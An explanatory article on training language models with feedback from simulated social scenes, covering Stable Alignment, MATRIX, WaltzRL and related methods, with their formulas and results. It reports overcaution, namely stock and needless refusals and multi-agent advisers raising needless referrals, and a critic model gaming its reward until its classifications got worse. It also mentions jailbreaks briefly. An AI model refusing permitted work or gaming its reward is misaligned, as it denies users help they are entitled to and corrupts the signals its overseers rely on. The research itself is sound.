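# Fine-tuning language models on interaction data from simulated social scenes

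## What does it mean to train a language model on simulated social scenes?

A simulated social scene is a text-based situation in which language models play people who act, react and comment on one another. Some researchers use these scenes to produce training data. They present a group of characters with a question or conflict, record what the characters say about it, and train a language model on the record. The usual aim is a model that behaves better towards people, such as one that declines to help with a theft or considers everyone its advice affects. The scenes replace work that paid human raters do in ordinary training.

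### How developers ordinarily train a model

A large language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers run a vast body of writing through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whatever word, or part of a word, came next. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next piece of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

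OpenAI's training of InstructGPT shows the standard recipe. The team hired 40 contractors to write example answers to users' prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a single score that predicted their rankings. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Preference training is the general name for methods that push a model towards answers that people, or AI judges, prefer in comparisons.

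The mathematics is short, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out clearly. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If answer $y_1$ scores $d$ points more than answer $y_2$, the usual assumption is that people prefer $y_1$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

so equal scores mean a coin toss and a lead of one point means about 73%. Reinforcement learning then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

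$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with weight $\beta$. Without this penalty, the model can drift toward text that the reward model scores unreliably, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets to the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the best model for the objective above has a known form, and that one can turn the formula around and read the reward off the model itself. The reward of an answer equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, that extra term cancels. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma$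 for the function that turns a score difference into a probability, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training on preference pairs raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger corrections when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. The algorithm requires only a starting model and a set of pairs, and it works the same way whether a person or a machine chose the preferred answer.

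Human preferences are expensive to collect, and even tens of thousands of them reveal little to an outsider about what the developer wanted. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) therefore let a model do much of the judging, under about ten written principles. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model first recommends an app. Asked what is harmful about that answer, the same model identifies the invasion of privacy. The researchers then ask it for a rewrite, which advises against the plan and warns of legal trouble. After repeated rounds, they fine-tune a model on the final versions. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers under a principle, and its choices replace human preferences about harm, though human raters still judge helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels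 for harm.

Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues did this work, has since replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models use that document to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. Constitutional AI already includes a reaction and a revision, so it is the natural comparison for training on social scenes. But the reaction is a critique based on a rule, and no character in the text stands to gain or lose anything.

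### How a language model plays a person

A model can supply such characters because it learned from text that is full of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a prompt can draw on the same ability by setting a scene and sketching a character. The most likely continuation is then roughly what such a person would say. Both papers also treat the helpful assistant that users normally meet as a character of this kind. A language model prompted to act as one participant in a scene is a social agent.

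These characters are less fixed than they seem. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and keeps to it, whereas a model generates answers that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object, so regenerating the final reveal may produce a different object that fits just as well. Likewise, a simulated neighbour's opinions exist only to the extent that the text has established them. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models tend to break character over long dialogues and that instructions about style of speech are not enough to prevent it. Some designs therefore store each agent's past answers and add the relevant ones to its prompt.

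Researchers began filling whole communities with such characters in 2022 and 2023. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to expand a handful of sample personas into a thousand and write their posts and replies, including those of trolls, for an online forum that did not yet exist, so that its designer could see what might go wrong. Participants who saw a real and a generated conversation side by side confused the two 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) put 25 characters into a small simulated town, where each kept a written log of its experiences, drew general conclusions from it, and planned its days accordingly. The researchers gave one character the wish to throw a Valentine's Day party, and over two simulated days the invitations spread and guests turned up at the right time.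 Some of the characters spoke with a stiff formality that came from the underlying language model. Both projects aimed for believable behaviour, a less demanding standard than accuracy, and neither trained a model on what the characters did.

### From a scene to a trained model

Methods for training language models on simulated social scenes differ a good deal, but they all pose a situation, let agents react to it, turn the reactions into ratings or revisions, and train a model on the result.

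Suppose a user complains that a flatmate never washes up, and asks for a message to send to the flat's group chat. Developers need thousands of situations like this, which they either take from existing collections or have a model write. A model then drafts an answer, in this case a sarcastic message that names the flatmate in front of everybody.

The agents now react to the draft. One plays the flatmate, who has been working nights and feels humiliated, and another plays the third person in the flat, who wants no part in the quarrel. Most training algorithms need something more definite than written comments, so a simulated judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, is also prompted to score the draft from 1 to 7 and give a written reason. The draft gets a 2. The drafting model receives the comments and rewrites the draft as a private message that asks whether everything is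 all right and proposes a rota, and this version gets a 6.

Training can use this record in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the better message when given the request. DPO, or a similar method, uses both messages and trains the model to prefer the better one. The written reasons can also teach a model to criticise a draft. After training, the model answers the next complaint about dirty dishes directly, without simulating a scene, and if the training worked, its answer is closer to the second message than to the first. The model also learns from anything the simulated flatmates got wrong.

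### The argument from human socialisation

A model can already compare answers under a written principle, but the argument for the extra work of simulating social scenes is based on how people learn norms. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* that people learn norms by acting, seeing how others respond and adjusting, whereas language models train in "social isolation". They think this is why models recite stock refusals, handle unfamiliar situations badly and give in to hostile prompts. If people learn from reactions, then reactions might also teach a model something that a score alone leaves out.

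Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, follow the psychologist Michael Tomasello in dividing human social learning into imitation, instruction and collaboration between learners. They compare pretraining to imitation and learning from human feedback to instruction. So a model that has been through preference training has already had some social feedback, though it seems fair to call it poor. A ranking doesn't include reasons, the reward model reduces it to a number, and the model never gets to try again after a complaint. The case for simulated scenes is then that they add the missing detail cheaply.

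But the other characters in these scenes are also played by models. A parent who scolds a child knows things the child does not and may really be hurt, but in the washing-up scene the same kind of text predictor writes both the offence and the complaint. Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* that their scenes create no new knowledge and work by activating what the model already contains about social norms.

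Simulation could still help a lot when a model has learned something but doesn't use it. For example, a model may have learned that public shaming hurts but not apply this when drafting a sarcastic message, and a written reaction from a simulated flatmate prompts it to do so. Simulation cannot help where the base model, from which developers build the agents and judges, has learned a norm wrongly or not at all. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simulations with publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream values, and that representing some groups' judgments may require models trained on data from those communities.

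Human raters are not a neutral standard either. Ouyang and colleagues said that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of its particular labelers and researchers, not human values at large. Still, a labeler can object for reasons that appear nowhere in the model's training text. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, a survey by Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024), uses categories that can obscure this difference. It classes social interaction with external tools as feedback from the environment, separate from feedback by other models. But a simulated flatmate can't check a language model's output the way a calculator can, by returning the right sum whatever the model predicted.

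### Three designs

How much this matters depends partly on who is in the scene and what they judge. In one design, Liu and colleagues' Stable Alignment, many agents judge one another. An agent shows its draft to others in a simulated society, collects their ratings and reasons, and revises. A panel of peers with no stake in the flat would judge the washing-up message. Liu and colleagues ran their agents on OpenAI models much larger than the one they trained, so some of the gain may be distillation, in which a model picks up the habits of a stronger one by training on its outputs.

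Pang and colleagues' system, MATRIX, instead simulates stakeholders by having one model play everyone whom an answer would affect. The model would invent the flatmates, play out what happens after the message arrives, and revise the draft in view of the consequences. No stronger model takes part, which rules out distillation from outside, but the simulation then relies on the model's own assumptions about how flatmates behave.

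A third design uses whole conversations between role-players. In *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), two characters with private goals talk over many turns, GPT-4 rates how well each achieves its goal, and the better-rated conversations become training data. One character might want the dishes done and the other to sleep after a night shift. The model learns from how characters behave in a social situation, whereas the other two designs train it mainly on answers to a request. The conversations involve persistence and bargaining as well as tact, but they also introduce a new difficulty, because a character can reach its goal by treating the other one badly.

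More recent projects focus on the models that play the simulated people. *MIMESIS* (2026) is about training user simulators, models that play the human user, as practice environments for other agents. *OdysSim* (2026) is about building models specifically to simulate human behaviour. To the extent that such simulators learn from records of real people, some reactions in a scene can come from those records rather than from the norms that the trained model started with.

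## How do agents that rate and revise one another produce training data?

In Stable Alignment, the peer-judging method of Liu and colleagues, the agents finish their discussions before a separate, much smaller model starts to train on the record of them. The researchers therefore do not need to run a reward model during training.

### The simulated society

Liu and colleagues' simulation, SANDBOX, places one social agent in each cell of a ten-by-ten grid, which mainly determines which agents are neighbours. The researchers ran three such societies, each on a different OpenAI model: text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. The topics were 9,662 questions from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. A typical question is how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught.

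The agents have almost no individual character. The prompt for a draft gives the agent a number from 1 to 100 and, where possible, one of its own past answers. To find that answer, the system converts every question the agent has been asked into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks up the one closest to the new question. If the match is close enough, the system adds the old question and answer to the prompt. An agent that once advised against hiding a gambling debt would see that advice again when asked about a secret credit card. The system separately stores the comments and ratings that other agents have given the agent's answers. Liu and colleagues argue that agents without a memory could not build on experience, so the society as a whole would not improve.

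SANDBOX also contains observers, which rate answers but take no part in the discussion. They run on gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, and have no memory. An observer's earlier ratings therefore cannot affect its later ones, but this alone does not make it the objective judge that Liu and colleagues describe.

### One round of feedback

In a round of discussion, which Liu and colleagues call Back-Scatter, one agent gets a question and writes a draft. The system randomly picks some of the other agents, nearby or elsewhere on the grid, because people also discuss a matter with only a few of those around them. Each selected agent reads the question and the draft and replies with ratings and reasons. The first agent then revises its draft using the combined comments and its own memory. Observers rate both the draft and the revision.

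The agent then stores the revised answer in its memory, which constrains its later answers. For example, if the neighbours objected to its tip on emptying the cash register, the agent starts from the corrected answer when it is later asked about shoplifting. All agents also have a standing instruction, the SANDBOX rule, to make a better impression on others by bringing their responses closer to social values.

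The neighbours' comments shape the revision, but Liu and colleagues attach the observers' ratings to the answers for training. These ratings determine which answer training favours and by how much, and they come from gpt-3.5-turbo whichever model the society runs on.

### The rating instructions

Liu and colleagues published the prompts they used. To rate alignment, an agent sees the question and the draft answer, rates from 1 to 7 how well the answer fits "shared social values", and then gives its reason. The prompt describes an answer that fits these values as harmless (not toxic and will not cause harm to society), unbiased with respect to gender, ideology, race and so on, and honest and helpful (contains no false information and explains things step by step).

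The researchers wrote the standard for a good answer into the prompt, much as Bai and colleagues did with their written principles, so the agents do not work it out among themselves. The printed prompt contains neither a description of the rater nor its past opinions, and all the neighbours in a society run on the same model. When two neighbours disagree about a draft, the likely cause is therefore the randomness of text generation rather than a difference in outlook.

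Using a separate prompt, raters score engagement, also from 1 to 7, by how much they would like to keep talking to the agent that wrote the answer. This rating discourages the stock refusals that Liu and colleagues wanted to eliminate. They run each simulation until the product of the average alignment and engagement ratings stops rising. A society that refuses everything in the same dull sentence might average 7 for alignment and 2 for engagement, for a product of 14. One that explains its refusals and offers other help might average 6 and 5, for a product of 30. Liu and colleagues call the stopping point Pareto optimality, which usually means that no goal can be improved further without making another worse.

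### From records to training examples

Liu and colleagues turn the records into imitation, self-critic and realignment examples. The question about the cash register, with invented answers, can illustrate all three.

An imitation example teaches the model which answers to give. It consists of one question and several answers with different ratings, four in the final setup. If the question asks how to steal from an employer, the best answer might decline to help and suggest where someone short of money could turn, earning a rating of 7. A bare refusal might get a 5, a vague warning that employers tend to notice theft a 3, and a tip about the security camera's blind spot a 2.

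A self-critic example teaches the model to judge answers. The model sees the question and one answer, such as the tip about the camera, and learns to write the feedback that the answer received. Here the feedback would be a low rating and an explanation that the tip helps someone steal and may get a colleague into trouble.

A realignment example teaches the model to correct a bad answer in its prompt. The prompt contains the question, the tip about the camera and a request for a revision, and the desired output is the polite refusal. Versions of the paper differ on where the criticism comes from. In their July 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues supply the neighbours' comments along with the bad draft. In the published version's overview of the training stages, the model has to write the criticism itself before the better answer, which is why training on self-critic examples comes first. The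 researchers intended realignment as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Such prompts often contain harmful text for the model to continue, and realignment examples give it practice in rejecting that text.

The paper reports 169,000 examples, but its appendix gives about 42,000 for version 1.0 of the released data and 93,800 for version 2.0. The project's code repository, agi-templar's *Stable Alignment*, explains most of the discrepancy. It lists 93,800 examples as the full set for version 1 and 169,000 as the full set for version 2, and describes the public files as samples with imitation, self-critic and realignment examples in a 5:1:1 ratio. Keeping all 29,800 imitation examples of version 1 and sampling the others at that ratio would give about 41,700 examples, close to the appendix's 42,000.

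The full version 2 set contains 48,800 imitation examples, 94,600 self-critic examples and 25,600 realignment examples, so more than half of it is criticism. The text-davinci-002 society produced 18,200 of the realignment examples, and the GPT-4 society produced only 4,000. Liu and colleagues class text-davinci-002 as a model trained without a reward model, and it probably wrote more bad drafts than GPT-4. If so, better-behaved agents leave less to correct, and most of the realignment examples come from the worst-behaved agents.

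In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. They kept LLaMA out of the simulation to avoid model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when a model trains on its own output. The model they released to the public had a further source of values, because they fine-tuned it on answers that human raters had preferred in Anthropic's dataset before training it on any simulated data.

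### The contrastive loss

For self-critic examples, Liu and colleagues use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For imitation and realignment examples they use a method that they call contrastive preference optimization, which raises the probability of the best-rated answer in a group and lowers that of the others. Write $r_i$ for the rating of answer $i$, and $J_i$ for its loss, a number that falls as the model gives the answer a higher probability. Training minimises

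$$J_{\mathrm{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq \mathrm{best}} \max\{\,J_{\mathrm{best}} - J_i + (r_{\mathrm{best}} - r_i)\,M,\; 0\,\}$$

The first term alone is supervised fine-tuning on the best answer. The sum adds a penalty for every other answer that the model still makes too likely. The penalty is zero once an answer's loss exceeds that of the best answer by a margin equal to the gap between their ratings times a constant $M$. The lower an answer's rating, the less likely it must be relative to the best answer to avoid the penalty. The weight $\lambda$ scales the penalties.

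Suppose that, early in training, the four answers about the cash register have the losses in the table below, with $M = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. The camera tip has the lowest loss, so it is the most likely answer under the model.

| Answer | Rating | Loss | Margin | Before clipping | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with an offer of help | 7 | 1.2 | | | |
| Bare refusal | 5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
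| Vague warning | 3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tip about the camera | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The penalty for the camera tip is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.8. The bare refusal comes out at −0.1, which the formula clips to zero because the model already gives it a sufficiently lower probability than the best answer. The penalties add up to 1.3, so the total loss is 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 1.46.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix gives a different result because it first averages the three values, (−0.1 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.4, and clips only the average. The total is then 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.28. The preprint's equation instead clips each value and divides the sum by the size of the group, for a total of about 1.27.

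The discrepancy affects what the model learns. Under the printed equation, training makes the warning and the camera tip less likely, each with weight 0.2, and leaves the bare refusal alone. Under the pseudocode, all three answers contribute to a positive average, so training makes each less likely with a weight of about 0.07, including the bare refusal, which had already met its margin. The pseudocode also has an error in how it looks up ratings, and it matches them to the right losses only if the answers are ordered from worst to best. With the answers in the table's order, the pseudocode would give about 1.25.

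The choice of $M$ matters even more. The margin controls when training stops pushing down a bad answer, but not how hard it pushes. With a small $M$, training soon stops pushing down answers with middling ratings and concentrates on the worst ones. The example command in the code repository sets $M$ to 10. If the code follows the printed equation, even a one-point difference in rating then requires a difference in loss of 10, which a model would rarely reach. Training would therefore push down every answer except the best one equally hard, whether it was rated 5 or 2.

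Direct preference optimization uses only the order of two answers, and it compares the model's probabilities with those of the starting model. Contrastive preference optimization uses several answers and the size of the gaps between them, and its formula doesn't include the starting model. The first term of that formula keeps the model writing sensible text by continuing to train it on the best answer after the penalties have disappeared.

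### Later systems

Stable Alignment trains only the smaller model, not the agents or observers. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 train the judges as well. *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) starts with ten versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on a different kind of material. Two of them answer a question, and the other eight score both answers out of ten. The answer with the higher average score becomes the preferred one in a training pair, and all ten models train on the pairs by direct preference optimization. The team repeated this for eight rounds of 1,000 questions.

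Each model has a reputation, which rises when it wins a duel and falls when it loses, and its scores as a judge are weighted by that reputation. If a judge with three times the reputation of another gives an answer 8 points and the other gives it 4, the weighted average is 7 instead of 6. Jiang and colleagues want a surprise victory over a stronger model to earn more reputation than an expected one. However, their printed formula uses only the absolute size of the difference in reputation, so a strong model gains as much from beating a weak one as the weak one would from beating it.

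The argument for using a pool of models is that a single model tends to favour its own answers and to produce similar ones, which leaves little to learn from. SPARTA matched or beat four self-training methods on 10 of 12 test sets, and the improvement was statistically significant on five. For each test set, SPARTA reports the result from whichever of the ten models did best on separate validation data, so the results do not show that any single model improved on every test set. SPARTA also leaves out much of what makes Stable Alignment social, because the judges contribute only scores to the training data and no model revises an answer.

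*Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) uses a simpler method for a similar goal. Several openly available models jointly produce answers for supervised fine-tuning, then act together as the reward model that selects preference pairs. The aim is to distill the group's quality into a single model that costs less to run.

Written feedback plays a much larger role in WaltzRL, a system from Meta and Johns Hopkins University. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train one model to answer users and another to criticise the answers. If the critic judges that a draft is unsafe or refuses a harmless request, it writes advice for revising it. An answer earns a reward of 1 if a third model judges it both safe and free of needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The critic's reward is the revised answer's reward minus the draft's, so advice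 earns 1 if it turns a bad answer into a good one, -1 if it spoils a good answer, and 0 if it changes nothing. SANDBOX, by contrast, does not reward a neighbour for giving useful comments.

When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the critic for improvement regardless of whether it had classified the draft correctly, this reward came to dominate and the critic's classifications got worse. They therefore count an improvement only when the critic's classification of the draft matches the judge's. With both models in use, the share of unsafe responses on a set of jailbreak prompts fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and needless refusals on another test fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. The critic is still used after training, whereas a model trained by Stable Alignment answers without one.

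Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the critic's advice with a standard sentence based on the correct verdict, but this did worse than WaltzRL. Specific advice was especially important for getting the model to answer harmless questions it had refused. This result fits Liu and colleagues' case for written reactions.

*Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) makes the criticism mutual in PrefMind, a system that works with images and text. A critic comments on the judgments of the model that generates answers, and the generator learns to correct the critic. The two go on to improve an answer only if both of their judgments match human-verified preferences. Exchanges that fail this test are still used to train their judgment. The human-verified preferences give the agents' discussion an outside check, which SANDBOX does not have.

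*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) describes the recent system most similar to Back-Scatter, a platform for simulating social-science experiments, though it aims for reliable simulation rather than better conduct. One component scores an agent's output, another explains what is wrong with it, a third rewrites low-scoring outputs, and a fourth fine-tunes the agents' own model on the results. A person can take over any of these jobs. Over four rounds of direct preference optimization, two small models improved by 27.4% and 19.8% according to a language-model judge, with most of the gain in the first two or three rounds.

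Unlike these systems, which all rely on a judge's opinion of an answer, peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict what other respondents say, on the theory that informative, truthful answers do this best. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses this method to evaluate and train language models. In one experiment, three Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered questions from 85 domains, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model served as the expert in the scoring. The larger models received higher scores, so a weak expert was enough to distinguish between stronger models. But the method depends on answers carrying information about one another, and it gives no written advice on how to improve an answer.

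Another way to move beyond a shared checklist is to give the agents conflicting aims. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina et al., 2026) assigns opposed personas to two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model. One might want to keep costs down while the other insists on quality. They have up to seven turns to settle a dilemma, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator. GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed and scores the resulting answer from 0 to 5, with 0 for failing to agree. Training then adjusts what the model says during the negotiation, but not the wording of the final answer. The agents object to proposals because they conflict with their personas' aims, whereas every rater in SANDBOX applies the same definition of a good answer.

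## How does a model simulate the people its answer would affect?

Pang and colleagues built MATRIX, in which one model plays everyone an answer would affect and acts out what would happen if the user followed the advice. They compare this to a monopolylogue, a stage show in which one performer takes every part. The agents in SANDBOX, by contrast, rate an answer as outsiders.

### The characters and the modulator

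The model first drafts an answer and splits it into steps. These become the actions of the user agent, a character who asked the question and now carries out the advice. The model also invents reactive agents, the other people in the situation, and gives each a name, an age, character traits and a position in life. Some scenes also contain objects, such as a bank or a calculator. Objects don't act, but each has a written description that changes when a character acts on it, so if one character opens a safe, the next one finds it open.

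If the characters simply took turns to speak, they could do impossible things and would all know everything. To prevent this, Pang and colleagues add a modulator, which is the same model working from different prompts. The modulator keeps a log of the scene. It checks each action against the log and common sense, and rejects any that could not happen. When an action passes, the modulator updates any objects involved, writes a note on possible harm, and adds the action and the note to the log. It then decides which other characters could know about the action, and only those characters get to react, so characters can keep secrets and deceive each other.

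The scene ends when nobody has anything left to do, or earlier if a step of the draft makes no sense in the situation. In their experiments, Pang and colleagues allowed at most four roles and twelve interactions. The modulator then summarises the log, and the model uses the summary to criticise and revise its draft. The simulation uses no outside source of facts, so if the model wrongly believes that a cashier can open the vault alone, the modulator will allow the cashier to do so.

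### A bank robbery, from question to training data

In one example from Pang and colleagues, a user asks how to steal money from a bank. The model, which has had no safety training, drafts four methods: armed robbery, card skimmers on cash machines, online fraud and terrorist attacks. It then invents a robber with money troubles, a bank employee and a policeman.

The robber first studies the bank's security, and the modulator records that this could damage trust in banks. He tries to get into the vault, the employee tries to talk him out of it, and he escapes with the money. The modulator then records losses and distress for customers and staff, and the chance that the robber will end up in court. Finally, the policeman steps up patrols and investigates, and the modulator records that innocent people could die.

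This scene is rather thin. Only the robbery takes place, though the summary also condemns skimming and fraud. One note is repeated word for word, and most of the notes are general remarks about bank robbery that a model could have written without simulating any characters.

For the revision, the model receives the question, the draft and the summary. The prompt presents the simulated consequences as what will happen if the user follows the draft, rather than as one possible outcome. Pang and colleagues want answers like the fine-tuned model's reply to a similar question, how to burn a car to destroy evidence. The reply warns that destroying evidence is a serious offence, mentions air pollution and the danger of the fire spreading, and recommends talking to a lawyer. GPT-4 refused the same request in one sentence.

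Running a MATRIX simulation for every question raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average answer time from about 3.5 seconds to 342 seconds. Pang and colleagues therefore use MATRIX to prepare training data, starting from 6,000 helpful and 6,000 harmful examples in Anthropic's public dataset. A training example about the bank would pair the user's question with the revised answer and leave out the draft and the criticism. Supervised fine-tuning on such pairs teaches the model to give the revised kind of answer without running a simulation. The fine-tuned model takes about 6 seconds per answer, rather than 3.5, because its answers are longer. The training data also include records of the simulated scenes, which help the model stay good at simulation in case someone wants to run MATRIX on it again.

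### The theorem

Pang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that MATRIX does better than criticism based on fixed written rules, as in Constitutional AI. They compare the probability that each method's revised answer is both harmless and helpful. The fixed critique is the same text for every question, and $\xi$ is its highest probability of success on any question.

MATRIX produces $n$ notes on possible harm. Write $P$ for the probability of a good answer when the model sees all of them, and $p_i$ for the probability when it sees only note $i$. The argument has three assumptions:

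- **Collective advantage:** all the notes together work at least as well as any single one, so $P \ge p_i$ for every $i$.
- **Stable critique generation:** some number $\lambda$ limits how far single notes fall short of the full set, whatever the value of $n$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{P}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n} \le \lambda$$

- **Alignment chance:** on every question, MATRIX has at least some fixed chance above zero of producing a good answer.

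A small $\lambda$ means that even single notes work well. If the full set always succeeds, $\lambda = 0.1$ requires single notes to have a geometric mean success rate of about 90%, and $\lambda = 0.5$ requires about 61%.

Under these assumptions, Pang and colleagues conclude that MATRIX does at least as well as the fixed critique on every question if

$$\sqrt{\xi} < 1 - \sqrt{1 - e^{-\lambda}}$$

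For $\lambda = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $1 - \sqrt{0.095} \approx 0.69$, so $\xi$ can be at most about 0.48. For $\lambda = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 0.37, which limits $\xi$ to about 0.14.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that no event in a scene could prompt a note as useful as the fixed critique. Each note would then succeed with probability at most $2\sqrt{\xi} - \xi$, and stable critique generation would limit the success probability of $n$ notes together to $\left(e^{\lambda}(2\sqrt{\xi} - \xi)\right)^n$. The condition on $\xi$ is equivalent to $e^{\lambda}(2\sqrt{\xi} - \xi) < 1$, so this limit would shrink towards zero as the scene got longer, which contradicts the alignment chance. Some events must therefore be able to prompt a note that useful. In an endless scene one of them is certain to occur, and by collective advantage the full set of notes does at least as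 well as the note it prompts.

### How much the assumptions already grant

Collective advantage and stable critique generation nearly settle the matter by themselves. If no $p_i$ is larger than $P$, the product of all of them is at most $P^n$, so the inequality for $\lambda$ gives $P \le e^{n\lambda}P^n$. As long as $P$ is above zero, it follows that

$$P \ge e^{-\lambda n/(n-1)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and twelve notes, $P$ is at least 0.90, so the assumptions already imply that MATRIX gives a good answer at least nine times out of ten. It would then match any fixed critique with $\xi$ up to 0.90, which makes the theorem's limit of 0.48 stricter than necessary. But the theorem assumes that simulated scenes lead to such useful notes, which is the very claim a sceptic would question.

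The condition on $\xi$ is also much harder to meet than it looks, because $\xi$ is a maximum over all questions and a single easy question can violate it. In Bai and colleagues' example of the neighbour's wifi, criticism under a written principle led to a good revision. If a fixed critique led to a good revision there nine times out of ten, $\xi$ would be at least 0.9, and $\lambda$ would have to be below 0.003. Pang and colleagues expect $\xi$ to be small because general rules are too abstract to guide a model on particular questions, which may be true of hard questions, but $\xi$ depends on the easiest one.

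The theorem also relies on a wrong description of Constitutional AI, where only the principles are fixed and the model writes a new critique of each answer. MATRIX itself uses a fixed, human-written request for criticism. The actual difference between the two methods is that the model in MATRIX reads about an event before it criticises. Finally, the proof treats events as independent draws from an endless supply, but the events in a simulated scene depend on one another, and there are at most twelve.

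Pang and colleagues found some evidence for collective advantage, with a win rate above 70% when using notes from more than four interactions and only just above 50% with a note from one. But more advisers can also make decisions worse. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested whether eight language models would go along with a request at work, refuse it or pass it to a higher authority, in situations drawn from aviation, policing and emergency management. Average accuracy was 59.9% when one agent advised the model on rules, hidden harm and the need for oversight together, but 55.5% when a separate specialist handled each concern. Needless referrals to a higher authority rose from 3.8% when a model decided alone to 28.3% with the three specialists, although the two smallest models were more accurate with the specialists than alone.

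Sheshanarayana and Magar warn that the result may not apply to other groups of agents, because all their specialists looked for risks. The result does seem relevant to MATRIX, whose notes are also only about harm. Adding more of these notes could make a model needlessly cautious.

### Taking each person's place without training

A model can also consider other people's positions without a simulated scene. *Skin-in-the-Game* (Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues, 2024) gives a model a series of prompts about a situation and its main character. The model identifies everyone with a stake, examines the main character's motives, and imagines the consequences for each person. It then takes each person's place and describes how strongly the action affects them. Finally, it estimates the best and worst outcomes and their likelihood, summarises, and gives a moral verdict. The title refers to the idea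 that people decide more responsibly when they bear the consequences. A model bears none, so Sel and colleagues call this simulated accountability.

They tested the method on three sets of multiple-choice moral questions. The table compares it with answering directly and with Thought Experiment, an earlier method that also uses several prompts but takes only one perspective.

| Test | Model | Direct answer | Thought Experiment | Skin-in-the-Game |
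|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Moral Scenarios | GPT-4 | 78% | 60% | 86% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42% | 54% | 71% |
| | Mistral-7B | 38% | 50% | 58% |
| Moral Stories | GPT-4 | 84% | 91% | 96% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| | Mistral-7B | 60% | 81% | 85% |
| ETHICS (commonsense morality) | GPT-4 | 97% | 95% | 99% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 96% | 96% |
| | Mistral-7B | 66% | 89% | 94% |

Skin-in-the-Game did best or tied for best in every row. It beat Thought Experiment by 8 to 26 percentage points on Moral Scenarios but by at most 5 points on the other two tests, so the evidence for using several perspectives is strongest on Moral Scenarios. Three older and weaker OpenAI models scored close to chance on most of the tests, so the prompts seem to help only a model that already understands the situations to some degree. The tests measure how well a model judges other people's conduct,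 which is a different skill from writing considerate advice.

Taking each person's place and assessing risks were among the most useful steps. Putting all the questions into a single prompt cut accuracy on Moral Scenarios to 20%, worse than asking for a direct answer. Sel and colleagues also found that accuracy was 71% when the model's risk assessment considered both the best and the worst case, and 62% when it considered only the worst. This is another reason to doubt MATRIX's exclusive focus on harm, at least for questions where the right answer is not obvious.

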